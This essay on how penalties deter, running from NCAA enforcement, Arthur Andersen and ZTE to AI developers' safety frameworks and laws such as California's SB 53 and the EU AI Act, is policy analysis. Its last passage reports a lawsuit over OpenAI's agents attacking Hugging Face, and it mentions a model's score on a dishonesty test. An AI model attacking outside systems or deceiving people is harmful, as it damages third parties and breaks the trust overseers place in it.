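The Senate passed the bill by 77 votes to 22 on 28 September 2026. *College sports bill inches ahead in the Senate* (Jalonick, 2026) reports that Majority Leader John Thune had argued that nobody else was going to fix college sport. Rick Scott, a Republican, thought the bill involved the federal government far too much, while Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the problem "a fake crisis" and wanted more protection for athletes. The National College Players Association's *Alarming NCPA Analysis of PCSA Finds University Immunity for Harming Athletes* (2026) objected that athletes could enforce many of their new rights only by suing, and that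 other parts of the bill could block those suits.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. House leaders have dropped their own amendments and scheduled a vote on the Senate's version for the coming week. Republicans will probably have to win a procedural vote by themselves first, and they can lose only two of their members (Saunders 2026, *The Senate's PCSA Gets a House Vote Next Week*). Yet 21 Republicans have asked for changes to the bill. Conference officials have heard that it has a 40% to 60% chance of passing, but Saunders estimates 10% to 15%.

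### Unwilling members or discredited rules?

One explanation is that universities wanted enforcement only against their rivals. The Power Four conferences created the Commission, but many of their members then declined to be bound by it. The cap it enforces is far more legally secure than the old ban on pay, because it comes from a settlement that a federal judge approved. If legal doubts were the main obstacle, schools should have been much more willing to accept this system than the last one.

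The other explanation is that the rules had lost their legal and public support, so no enforcer could have saved them. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the NCAA in *Alston*. Plenty of people defend paying players, and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Virginia evidently saw little political risk in suing to help athletes get paid. Universities still submit to punishment for conduct that hardly anyone defends, such as secretly filming opponents. Michigan dropped its appeal against fines of up to $35 million for illegal scouting, even though it had more money at stake than Tennessee did in 2023.

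The second explanation fits the NCAA's defeat over pay better, and the first fits the Commission's difficulties better, although state attorneys general made it hard for some willing universities to sign. Penn State complicates both explanations. It accepted enormous penalties from an enforcer with doubtful authority while the public was furious and the university was ashamed. Once the anger faded, a state senator's lawsuit was enough to undo much of what remained of the penalties. Public support can make up for weak legal authority for a while, but a four-year penalty may outlast that support. A regulator that punished an AI developer after a scandal could face the same problem.

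## When does an extreme penalty deter?

Penn State accepted its punishment partly because it feared a shutdown that most of the NCAA's executive committee may not have wanted. Fear of a penalty depends on its size and the chance of receiving it. Economists and criminologists have long argued about how the two combine, and most doubt that a larger penalty can make up for a very small chance of receiving it.

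### The expected cost of an offence

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice. A person breaks the law if he expects this to leave him better off than anything else he could do with the same time and money. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the gain, *f* is the penalty expressed in money, and *U* is the satisfaction the offender gets from a given sum. The first term covers the case in which a court convicts him, and the second covers the case in which he gets away with it.

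If the offender cares only about the average result, the formula becomes *Y* − *pf*. The penalty then deters him when *pf*, the chance of punishment times the penalty, exceeds the gain *Y*. Stigler's 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, an expected punishment of $100. Stigler called this a first approximation, because people differ in their attitude to risk. A cautious person fears a small chance of ruin more than a certain loss of the same expected size, and a gambler fears it less.

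Becker's model provides a strong argument for extreme penalties. A 20% chance of losing 50 and a 2% chance of losing 500 both have an expected loss of 10, but the second needs far fewer investigators. If offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those severely. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. The same argument is the best theoretical case for shutting down one football team in a generation.

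### The case against maximum penalties for everything

Stigler argued that punishing minor offences very severely weakens the deterrent against worse ones. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars, he wrote, might as well steal $5,000. Only extra punishment for the larger theft discourages a thief from choosing it over the smaller one, an effect Stigler called marginal deterrence. If the smaller theft already brings the maximum punishment, the larger one can't bring more.

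Suppose a company would gain 6 by concealing a minor fault in a product and 10 by concealing a dangerous one. If the expected penalty is 4 in both cases, the company nets 2 from concealing the minor fault and 6 from concealing the dangerous one, so it conceals the dangerous one. If the expected penalty is instead 5 for the minor fault and 11 for the dangerous one, the company still nets 1 from concealing the minor fault but loses 1 by concealing the dangerous one. The graduated penalty therefore deters the worse offence, though not the lesser one. The same reasoning applies to a cover-up, since an offender who already faces the maximum penalty risks no further penalty by destroying the evidence.

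Stigler also observed that punishing innocent people encourages crime. If someone who obeys the rules still has a chance *q* of punishment, breaking them raises the expected penalty by only (*p* − *q*) × *f*. A penalty of 60 with a 20% chance of conviction is an expected penalty of 12, enough to deter an offence worth 10. But if innocent people face a 5% chance of the same penalty, committing the offence raises the expected penalty by only 9, which is not enough to deter it.

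Stigler favoured lighter penalties for first offenders. A first offence may be almost accidental, so a heavy punishment would cost the state a lot and prevent little. Each later offence is better evidence of how inclined the offender is to break the rules. This is a reason to raise penalties with each repetition, as the NCAA does.

### How much can a company lose?

A company can't lose more than it has. Limited liability means that shareholders risk the money they invested, but they don't have to pay the company's fines and debts out of their other property. Once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger has no effect on them. The condition for deterrence becomes

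*p × (f or W, whichever is smaller) > Y*

where *W* is everything the company has to lose. Take a company worth 100 with a 5% chance of punishment. It can expect to lose at most 5, so no fine or shutdown will deter it from an offence worth 10. The enforcer would have to raise the chance of punishment above 10%.

This cap undermines the policy of rare but enormous penalties, because the penalty cannot keep growing to make up for poor detection. The cap matters most for companies that are small or nearly insolvent. A start-up that will fail without a breakthrough has little to lose by breaking a rule to get one.

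The managers who decide whether to break a rule may, like college coaches, have left before the penalty arrives, and may have collected several years of bonuses by then. A penalty that would ruin the shareholders can therefore seem remote to them.

### Certainty and severity

Real offenders seem to respond much more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, although in the simple version of the model doubling either one deters equally. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviewed decades of research on crime and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

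Nagin singled out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Two examined young people who had just reached the age at which they would be tried in adult courts, which give harsher sentences than juvenile courts. One used Florida criminal records and the other a national survey, and neither found a clear fall in offending. A third study found no apparent effect from much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. But the researchers calculated that the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

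The remaining study, a randomised trial, tested a much milder threat. People who had not paid their court fines faced a short stay in jail, which they were almost certain to serve if they still did not pay. The threat proved a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin reads the five studies as showing that lengthening a short sentence deters people, while lengthening an already long one adds little or no deterrence.

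Research on policing supports this. In a randomised experiment in high-crime places, roughly doubling police patrols reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks officers deter crime mainly by being visible beforehand, and less by making arrests afterwards.

All this evidence concerns individuals, and most of it concerns street crime, so it may not apply to companies. Companies have lawyers and accountants to work out the odds, and may pay more attention to an unlikely but ruinous penalty than a teenage car thief does. The type of crime may matter too. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud were less affected. Corporate offences are more like fraud, which patrols can't see.

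Nagin's conclusion is also narrower than the slogan that certainty beats severity, because it covers only the chance that the police catch an offender. He had no comparable evidence for laws that make prison automatic after an arrest, and the trial with unpaid fines comes closest to testing them. His review therefore strongly supports better detection, but gives weaker support for punishing a larger share of the offenders an enforcer has already found.

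### Will the enforcer carry out the threat?

Becker's model lets society choose its penalties in advance and takes for granted that officials will impose them. But by the time an official has to decide, the offence has already happened and punishment cannot undo it. The official has to weigh the harm the penalty would do to bystanders against its effect on future offenders. A rational enforcer carries out the threat only if

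*benefit to future compliance > collateral harm*

An offender who expects the collateral harm to be greater can ignore the threat, however frightening it sounds.

Rare, extreme penalties are especially hard to impose. A penalty that does 500 units of harm to bystanders and is imposed 2% of the time does the same harm on average as one that does 10 units and is imposed every time. But the official who handles the one case in fifty must decide whether to inflict all 500 units at once, when customers, employees and politicians want to stop it. Fines are easier to impose because, as Becker noted, they mostly move money from the offender to somebody else, whereas most other punishments also hurt people who did nothing wrong.

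In a simple example, an offence is worth 10 to a company and the enforcer detects 20% of offences. The enforcer could threaten a shutdown, which it would rarely dare to impose, or a fine, which it would almost always impose.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Share of detected cases | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1,000 | 2% | 0.20 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 4 |
| Fine | 60 | 90% | 0.20 × 0.90 × 60 = 10.8 |

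Only the fine deters, although the shutdown is nearly 17 times as large.

The result depends on the invented numbers. The shutdown would deter if the enforcer imposed it in more than 5% of detected cases, but the NCAA closed a team in only 0.36% of its major Division I cases. The fine barely deters. If detection fell from 20% to 18%, the fine's expected cost would drop to 9.72 and the offence would become worthwhile. Using both penalties leaves more margin. If the enforcer fined 90% of the offenders it detected and shut down another 2%, the expected cost would be 14.8, and detection could fall to about 14% before the offence became worthwhile.

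An enforcer can make its threat more believable by giving up some of its discretion, as NCAA members tried to do with the 1985 rule. It can also reduce the harm to bystanders, for example by giving customers time to find another supplier. The threat is more believable still if the enforcer expects to judge hundreds more cases, because it then gains much more from a reputation for keeping its word than it would with only two or three cases ahead.

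### A severe penalty held in reserve

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals without exhausting them, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified features that the lasting arrangements had in common, including graduated sanctions. When a user broke a rule, other users or officials who answered to them usually imposed a small penalty at first.

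Some Japanese villages, for instance, employed guards known as detectives to patrol their shared mountain land. A villager caught cutting plants out of season could normally settle the matter with some cash or saké. The village could cut off social contact with more stubborn offenders and, as a last resort, banish them.

Ostrom argued that such small penalties can work because most people are willing to obey a rule if they believe others are obeying it too. A modest fine shows the offender that somebody noticed, and reassures everyone else that they are not being taken advantage of. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule in an emergency might only make him resentful. But these villagers also worked alongside one another, so they had a good chance of spotting a violation. Her cases therefore support light first penalties where monitoring is close, but are much weaker evidence for them where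 offences are easy to hide.

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a similar idea for business in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. It then suspends the company's licence and, at the top of the pyramid, revokes it. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when the company cooperates.

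The threat of the most severe penalty makes the milder ones work. Suppose a regulator fines a company 60. If resisting brings a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost the company 1,000, the expected cost of resisting is 100, so paying the fine is cheaper. Even if the regulator never closes a company, its power to do so might be the reason it can collect every fine. But Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only serious power is to revoke licences will seldom use it, because revocation is out of proportion to most offences. Companies will then realise that they can get away with all but the most outrageous conduct.

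A sceptic would argue that a penalty stops deterring if it is never used. Each time the regulator considers the penalty and declines to impose it, companies have more reason to think it never will. Its staff may also forget how to close a company, or never learn. Defenders of graduated sanctions reply that a penalty may go unused because it deters the conduct it is meant to punish.

Either side could be right about a particular regulator, and its record of suspensions, the next most severe penalty, can help show which. If hardly any companies are suspended because they comply earlier, the lack of revocations is a good sign. If the same companies are suspended repeatedly and none ever loses its licence, they have learned that the regulator won't carry out its threat. The NCAA's record looks more like the second case, since repeat offenders almost always kept their teams.

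The pyramid also shares a weakness with the NCAA's leniency towards schools that cooperate, because a company can break a rule and then comply at the first warning. It has no reason to obey from the start unless the penalties at the lower steps outweigh what it gains from the violation, even after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

### Arthur Andersen and the companies that survived

Many American lawyers concluded from the fall of Arthur Andersen that a prosecution could put a company out of business. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, and its clients included Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. Prosecutors investigated Andersen for destroying documents related to Enron. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) recounts that prosecutors tried to negotiate a guilty plea and, when the talks failed, charged the firm with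 one count of obstruction of justice.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and by August the firm had closed its US operations, according to a Cato Institute commentary. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court did not declare Andersen innocent, but its ruling came too late to save the business.

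Andersen's formal sentence was only a $500,000 fine and probation. The firm collapsed because its clients left, many before the verdict, and because a convicted firm could not keep auditing public companies. Nagin describes a similar effect on individuals, who can lose their standing with friends and employers as soon as the police arrest them. An enforcer can't adjust this kind of penalty to fit the offence or give the clients back after an appeal.

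*Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the standard arguments about capital punishment to Andersen's case and concludes that the firm's "death penalty" was justified. The Supreme Court's ruling makes that conclusion hard to accept. One of the main arguments against capital punishment is the risk of an irreversible mistake, and the courts found a serious mistake in Andersen's case after the firm was gone.

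Andersen's collapse may have frightened other companies, but it also made prosecutors more cautious. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, defence lawyers kept repeating that thousands of innocent employees had lost their jobs, and the story helped move prosecutors away from convicting companies. They turned to deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company typically pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge if it complies.

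*Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) found that no publicly traded company convicted of a crime between 2001 and 2010 failed because of the conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still trading on the same stock exchange under the same name, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms, and four had failed for reasons other than the conviction.

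The study shows that most large companies can survive a conviction, but not that all can. None of the 51 companies failed, which is statistically consistent with a failure risk of up to about 6%. Prosecutors may also have spared the companies most likely to collapse. Andersen was a partnership, so a study of publicly traded companies would not have included it.

Markoff accepts that a conviction could destroy companies that would lose the right to carry on their core business. He would reserve deferred prosecution agreements for them and prosecute the rest. This would protect employees and customers, but it would also give the companies with the most to fear from a conviction the best chance of avoiding one. His argument that prosecutors had been treating an ordinary conviction as a shutdown matters more for deterrence. If a conviction is severe but survivable, prosecutors can use it more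 often.

Huawei, a very large Chinese technology company, will soon provide more evidence. In November 2026 a federal jury in New York found it and three of its subsidiaries guilty of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). It is too early to tell how the conviction will affect Huawei's business.

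### ZTE's three months without American parts

In 2018 the US government deliberately stopped the business of ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that depended on American components. In March 2017 ZTE had admitted 380 violations of US export rules and settled charges that included illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, according to the Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). ZTE paid $892 million, and the department suspended the other $300 million. The department also suspended a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American exports, which it could activate if the company broke the agreement.

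ZTE therefore faced the threat of a severe penalty, yet within four months it lied to the department. It had promised to discipline employees involved in the violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) records that ZTE, in letters sent in November 2016 and July 2017, made false statements about the discipline of 39 of them. It had paid full bonuses to people who had broken the law. ZTE admitted the false statements in March 2018, only after the department had asked for proof of the discipline. The company may have assumed that nobody would check, in which case the length of the ban would have done little to deter it.

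The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE called it unfair in a statement carried in Light Reading's *ZTE Hits Back at US Dept. of Commerce Over 'Denial Order'* (2018). The United States could not have shut ZTE down directly, but the ban cut off its supplies. Fortune (2018) reported that by early May the company had run out of parts from suppliers such as Qualcomm and Intel and had ceased its "major operating activities".

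In April, the Commerce Department insisted that the ban on ZTE had nothing to do with trade disputes. On 13 May, President Trump announced on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because China was losing too many jobs. Shen (2018), in *Saving ZTE Isn’t Just About Chinese Jobs*, described this as a conciliatory move as Trump tried to avert a trade war, and pointed out that American companies also had a lot to lose.

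ZTE and the Department of Commerce signed a new settlement on 8 June, and the department lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after activating it. ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million into escrow, which the government could take after a further breach. With the $361 million ZTE had paid the department in 2017, the civil penalty came to $1.761 billion. ZTE also replaced its whole board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to employ a compliance team chosen by and answerable to the department, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The department could impose a new ban during those ten years.

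Another company could conclude that a seven-year ban amounts to three months and $1.4 billion if the offender is important enough for a president to rescue. That is still a heavy penalty. ZTE had accepted an independent monitor in 2017, but it replaced its whole board and took on a compliance team answerable to the department only after the ban. The ban seems to have worked much as the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid should, by making ZTE accept lesser penalties that it would otherwise have resisted, except that the government had to impose the ban before ZTE took it seriously.

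ZTE's later behaviour is harder to judge. In 2021 prosecutors charged a former ZTE research director with conspiring to bring Chinese scientists to the company's New Jersey laboratory on visas meant for work at a university. In *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022), the judge supervising ZTE's probation held the company responsible. He acknowledged that its compliance programme, almost non-existent in 2017, had improved, but wrote that ZTE "only cleaned up its act after getting caught again" and that the executives it removed in 2018 had chosen their own successors. The visa scheme ran from 2014 to October 2018, so most of it took place before the ban, and it is weak evidence of whether the ban deterred anything.

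The judge asked how the court could still punish ZTE. The company had already paid the maximum fine and reached the maximum term of probation, and he took no further action, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*. This was Stigler's problem, since the court had no heavier penalty left for another offence. The Commerce Department still had a suspended ban, which runs until 2028. The ban may not be relevant to ZTE's next settlement, however. Freifeld and Lynch (2025), in *China’s ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, reported that the company might pay more than $1 billion over foreign bribery allegations that were already years old.

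## What penalties do AI developers face now for breaking safety commitments?

The Commerce Department could cut ZTE off from American suppliers because ZTE had signed an agreement that set out the penalty for breaking it. Most AI safety policies involve no second party. The developer writes the policy, decides whether it has followed it, and can change it afterwards. Some American states can now fine developers for breaking some of these promises, usually up to $1 million, while the European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

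### Who judges a breach of a voluntary policy?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. The frameworks differ in detail, Gallagher explains, but each sets levels of risk that a model might reach and lists the safeguards the company will put in place at each level. The Seoul promises came with no penalty for a company that ignored its framework.

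In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability under its framework. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI admitted on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the framework was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

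OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. But the company may never have to apply a safeguard that depends on an ability it can't measure. No independent body could settle the argument before the model went on sale.

Google's case, from the same month, depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further evaluations and that these showed the update was safe.

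Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with separate safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model, though Google's account may be accurate. Still, the framework refers to performance, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial, whichever model produced it. The remaining dispute is whether Google did the new evaluations in time and how much of them it should have published.

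xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 is the easiest case to judge, because the company's policy contained a number and the model exceeded it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same test of dishonesty, just inside the 50% limit. Precise promises are the most useful to outsiders and the most embarrassing to break, so a company that has been caught out once has a reason to be vaguer next time.

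Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, looks for breaches and campaigns against them, so its reading of a disputed clause is unlikely to favour the company. Even if its reading is right, the consequence in all three cases was bad publicity.

A company can build some enforcement into its own structure. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned stock-market listing, describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. In principle, the trustees could replace most of the board after a serious breach, which would be a heavier personal penalty for the directors than any in American AI law. But they might not do so, and nothing obliges them to publish a scale of penalties as the NCAA does.

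### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a matching safeguard in place or pause. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the central commitment to pause.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure and made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

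Karnofsky describes the same problem that the NCAA has with its shutdown penalty. A pause would have hurt Anthropic so much that the people deciding whether a model had crossed the line had every reason to find that it had not. Anthropic was also judging its own conduct, whereas the NCAA's committee had no team of its own at stake.

Researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's revision supports their prediction. The company may still pause, and it decided in November 2026, after dropping the promise, to delay training its next model. But a rival or a regulator can't rely on a pause that depends on what the chief executive thinks at the time.

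A university in Anthropic's position would have needed the votes of other NCAA members to change the rule.

### How California turns a policy into a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this voluntary system binding. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks its published framework violates state law, even if the law never required the particular safeguard.

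The penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four failures:

- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- not reporting a serious safety incident
- not complying with the developer's own framework

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, so competitors and injured customers can't bring a case under this clause.

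Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm, and a developer has a defence if it made a false statement reasonably and in good faith. The public will also see little of what developers report, because the California Legislature exempted two kinds of document from public records requests. These are the incident reports and the summaries of risks from internally used models that developers send to the state's emergency services office.

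GPT-5.3-Codex came out about a month after SB 53 took effect, so the argument over OpenAI's framework became a legal one. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law and that OpenAI disputed the accusation. If the policy had been purely voluntary, OpenAI would have had the final say on what its own ambiguous sentence meant, but under SB 53 the attorney general could ask a judge to interpret it.

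The weakness of this arrangement is that the law penalizes developers for breaking their commitments but doesn't require those commitments to be ambitious. The attorney general could bring ten possible cases against a company that commits to ten specific tests, but almost none against one that only promises to "consider appropriate measures." Anthropic's separate compliance document sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, as one would expect from a careful legal department. A developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains any important change within 30 days.

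Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended this flexibility. He argues that the technology is changing too quickly for politicians to specify good safeguards, and that technologists should take the lead. He is probably right about politicians, but the company concerned isn't the only alternative. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an expert body supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the listed companies themselves, writes the standards.

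A voluntary promise can also become enforceable without SB 53. If a company advertises a safeguard that it doesn't use, a state can sue it under ordinary consumer law for misleading the public. California has sued OpenAI on these grounds.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The limit rises to $3 million for later violations, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, so the sanctions are graduated but have only two levels.

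Illinois has concentrated on verification. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state requires this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should raise the chance of discovering a breach, which matters more for deterrence than a slightly larger fine. But their value depends on how demanding the audited document is. Gallagher notes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow.

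Neither California nor New York lets its regulators stop a company from releasing a model, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose these fines and order models off the market.

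Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a company that withholds information it has requested or refuses to let it examine a model. This resembles the NCAA's duty to cooperate, but the possible fine is much larger, so a developer can't count on a small fine for refusing to open its files.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious harm to public health or security, but Just Security notes that neither the Act nor the guidance on it specifies how much reduction is enough. A company facing a fine of billions would argue at length about what the law required. Because violations of vague duties are hard to prove, the Commission might prefer to start with clearer violations, such as missing documents.

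### How large are these fines?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended filing Nolan (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every eight minutes. Earlier in the year that took about half an hour, so the fine is now less than a third as large relative to revenue, without any change in the law.

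Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion. The table applies each maximum to that figure and adds the NCAA's heaviest standard fine for comparison.

| Penalty | Maximum | Applied to $68 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% of revenue |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% of revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | About $2 billion |
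| NCAA, Level I-Aggravated | $50,000 plus 10% of the programme's budget | About $6.8 billion |

Michigan's football programme had a budget of about $72 million when the NCAA fined it. California's maximum fine for one violation, scaled down from Anthropic's revenue to that budget, would be about $1,060, roughly what a school pays for using an ineligible player in two matches. California's attorney general would have to prove 6,800 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the total to reach 10% of Anthropic's revenue.

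The comparison isn't exact, because the NCAA takes a share of a team's spending, not its revenue. This makes little difference for Anthropic, which spent slightly more than it took in, with an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The European figure is a rougher approximation, because the Commission would use the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

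Restoring the $10 million maximum fine that California's legislators removed would hardly matter, since Anthropic would earn that much back in under an hour and a half. Tying the fine to revenue matters far more. A developer with $68 billion in revenue that sees a 1% chance of the maximum European fine faces an expected cost of about $20 million, which is 20 times what it would lose if California were certain to catch it.

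A court's finding that a developer had broken its own safety framework could hurt the developer more than the fine under California's SB 53, by driving away cautious customers and helping other people sue. Arthur Andersen's conviction did far more damage to the firm than its $500,000 fine. This may be the best argument for SB 53 as a deterrent. But customers left Andersen because an auditor's business depends on its reputation for honesty, and a company that relies on the best available coding model may be more forgiving of its developer.

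### How computing power decides who is covered

Fines apply only to developers the law covers, and legislators have mostly defined those developers by the computing power used to train their models. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), including later fine-tuning. It classes a frontier developer as large if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York also uses 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25, a tenth as many.

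Engineers often estimate the main part of training with a simple formula:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than half the American threshold but nearly five times the European one. If the developer then used another 6 × 10^25 operations on later stages of training, the model would exceed the American threshold too.

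Legislators chose computing power because a developer knows the figure before it releases a model, and because large training runs used to produce the most capable models. The second reason is becoming less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included some of the most capable models of their time, which Kaplan credited to rapid progress in algorithms. The figure reportedly already includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, so counting that stage would not put these models over the threshold.

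What this means depends on the law:

- **California.** A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Kaplan said "most", which leaves room for a few larger ones. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thought that Anthropic's biggest models might well exceed it. Anthropic has published a compliance framework, so it evidently treats itself as covered. But the framework and the safety report due at each release apply to frontier models, and a model below the line isn't one. Anthropic could therefore release a record-breaking model without owing California a report on it.
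- **New York.** The same gap will open in January, because the threshold is the same. It would also open in any other state that copied California's definition.
- **The European Union.** The lower threshold covers every model between 10^25 and 10^26. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and basic duties such as documentation apply to general-purpose models below the line.

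Nothing in Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Efficient training saves money regardless of the law. Whatever the motive, the effect on enforcement is the same, because a developer can do everything that worried legislators and still fall outside the definition they wrote.

California anticipated some of this by requiring its technology department to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The department can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to pass. A better measure will also be hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies base shared limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure can miss gains in ability. In Kaplan's figures, three successive Claude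 Sonnet models had almost identical results on it, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Anthropic would prefer to test what finished models can do, which is closer to what legislators care about but much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's business and the foundation linked to it. It relies on two laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the public shares.

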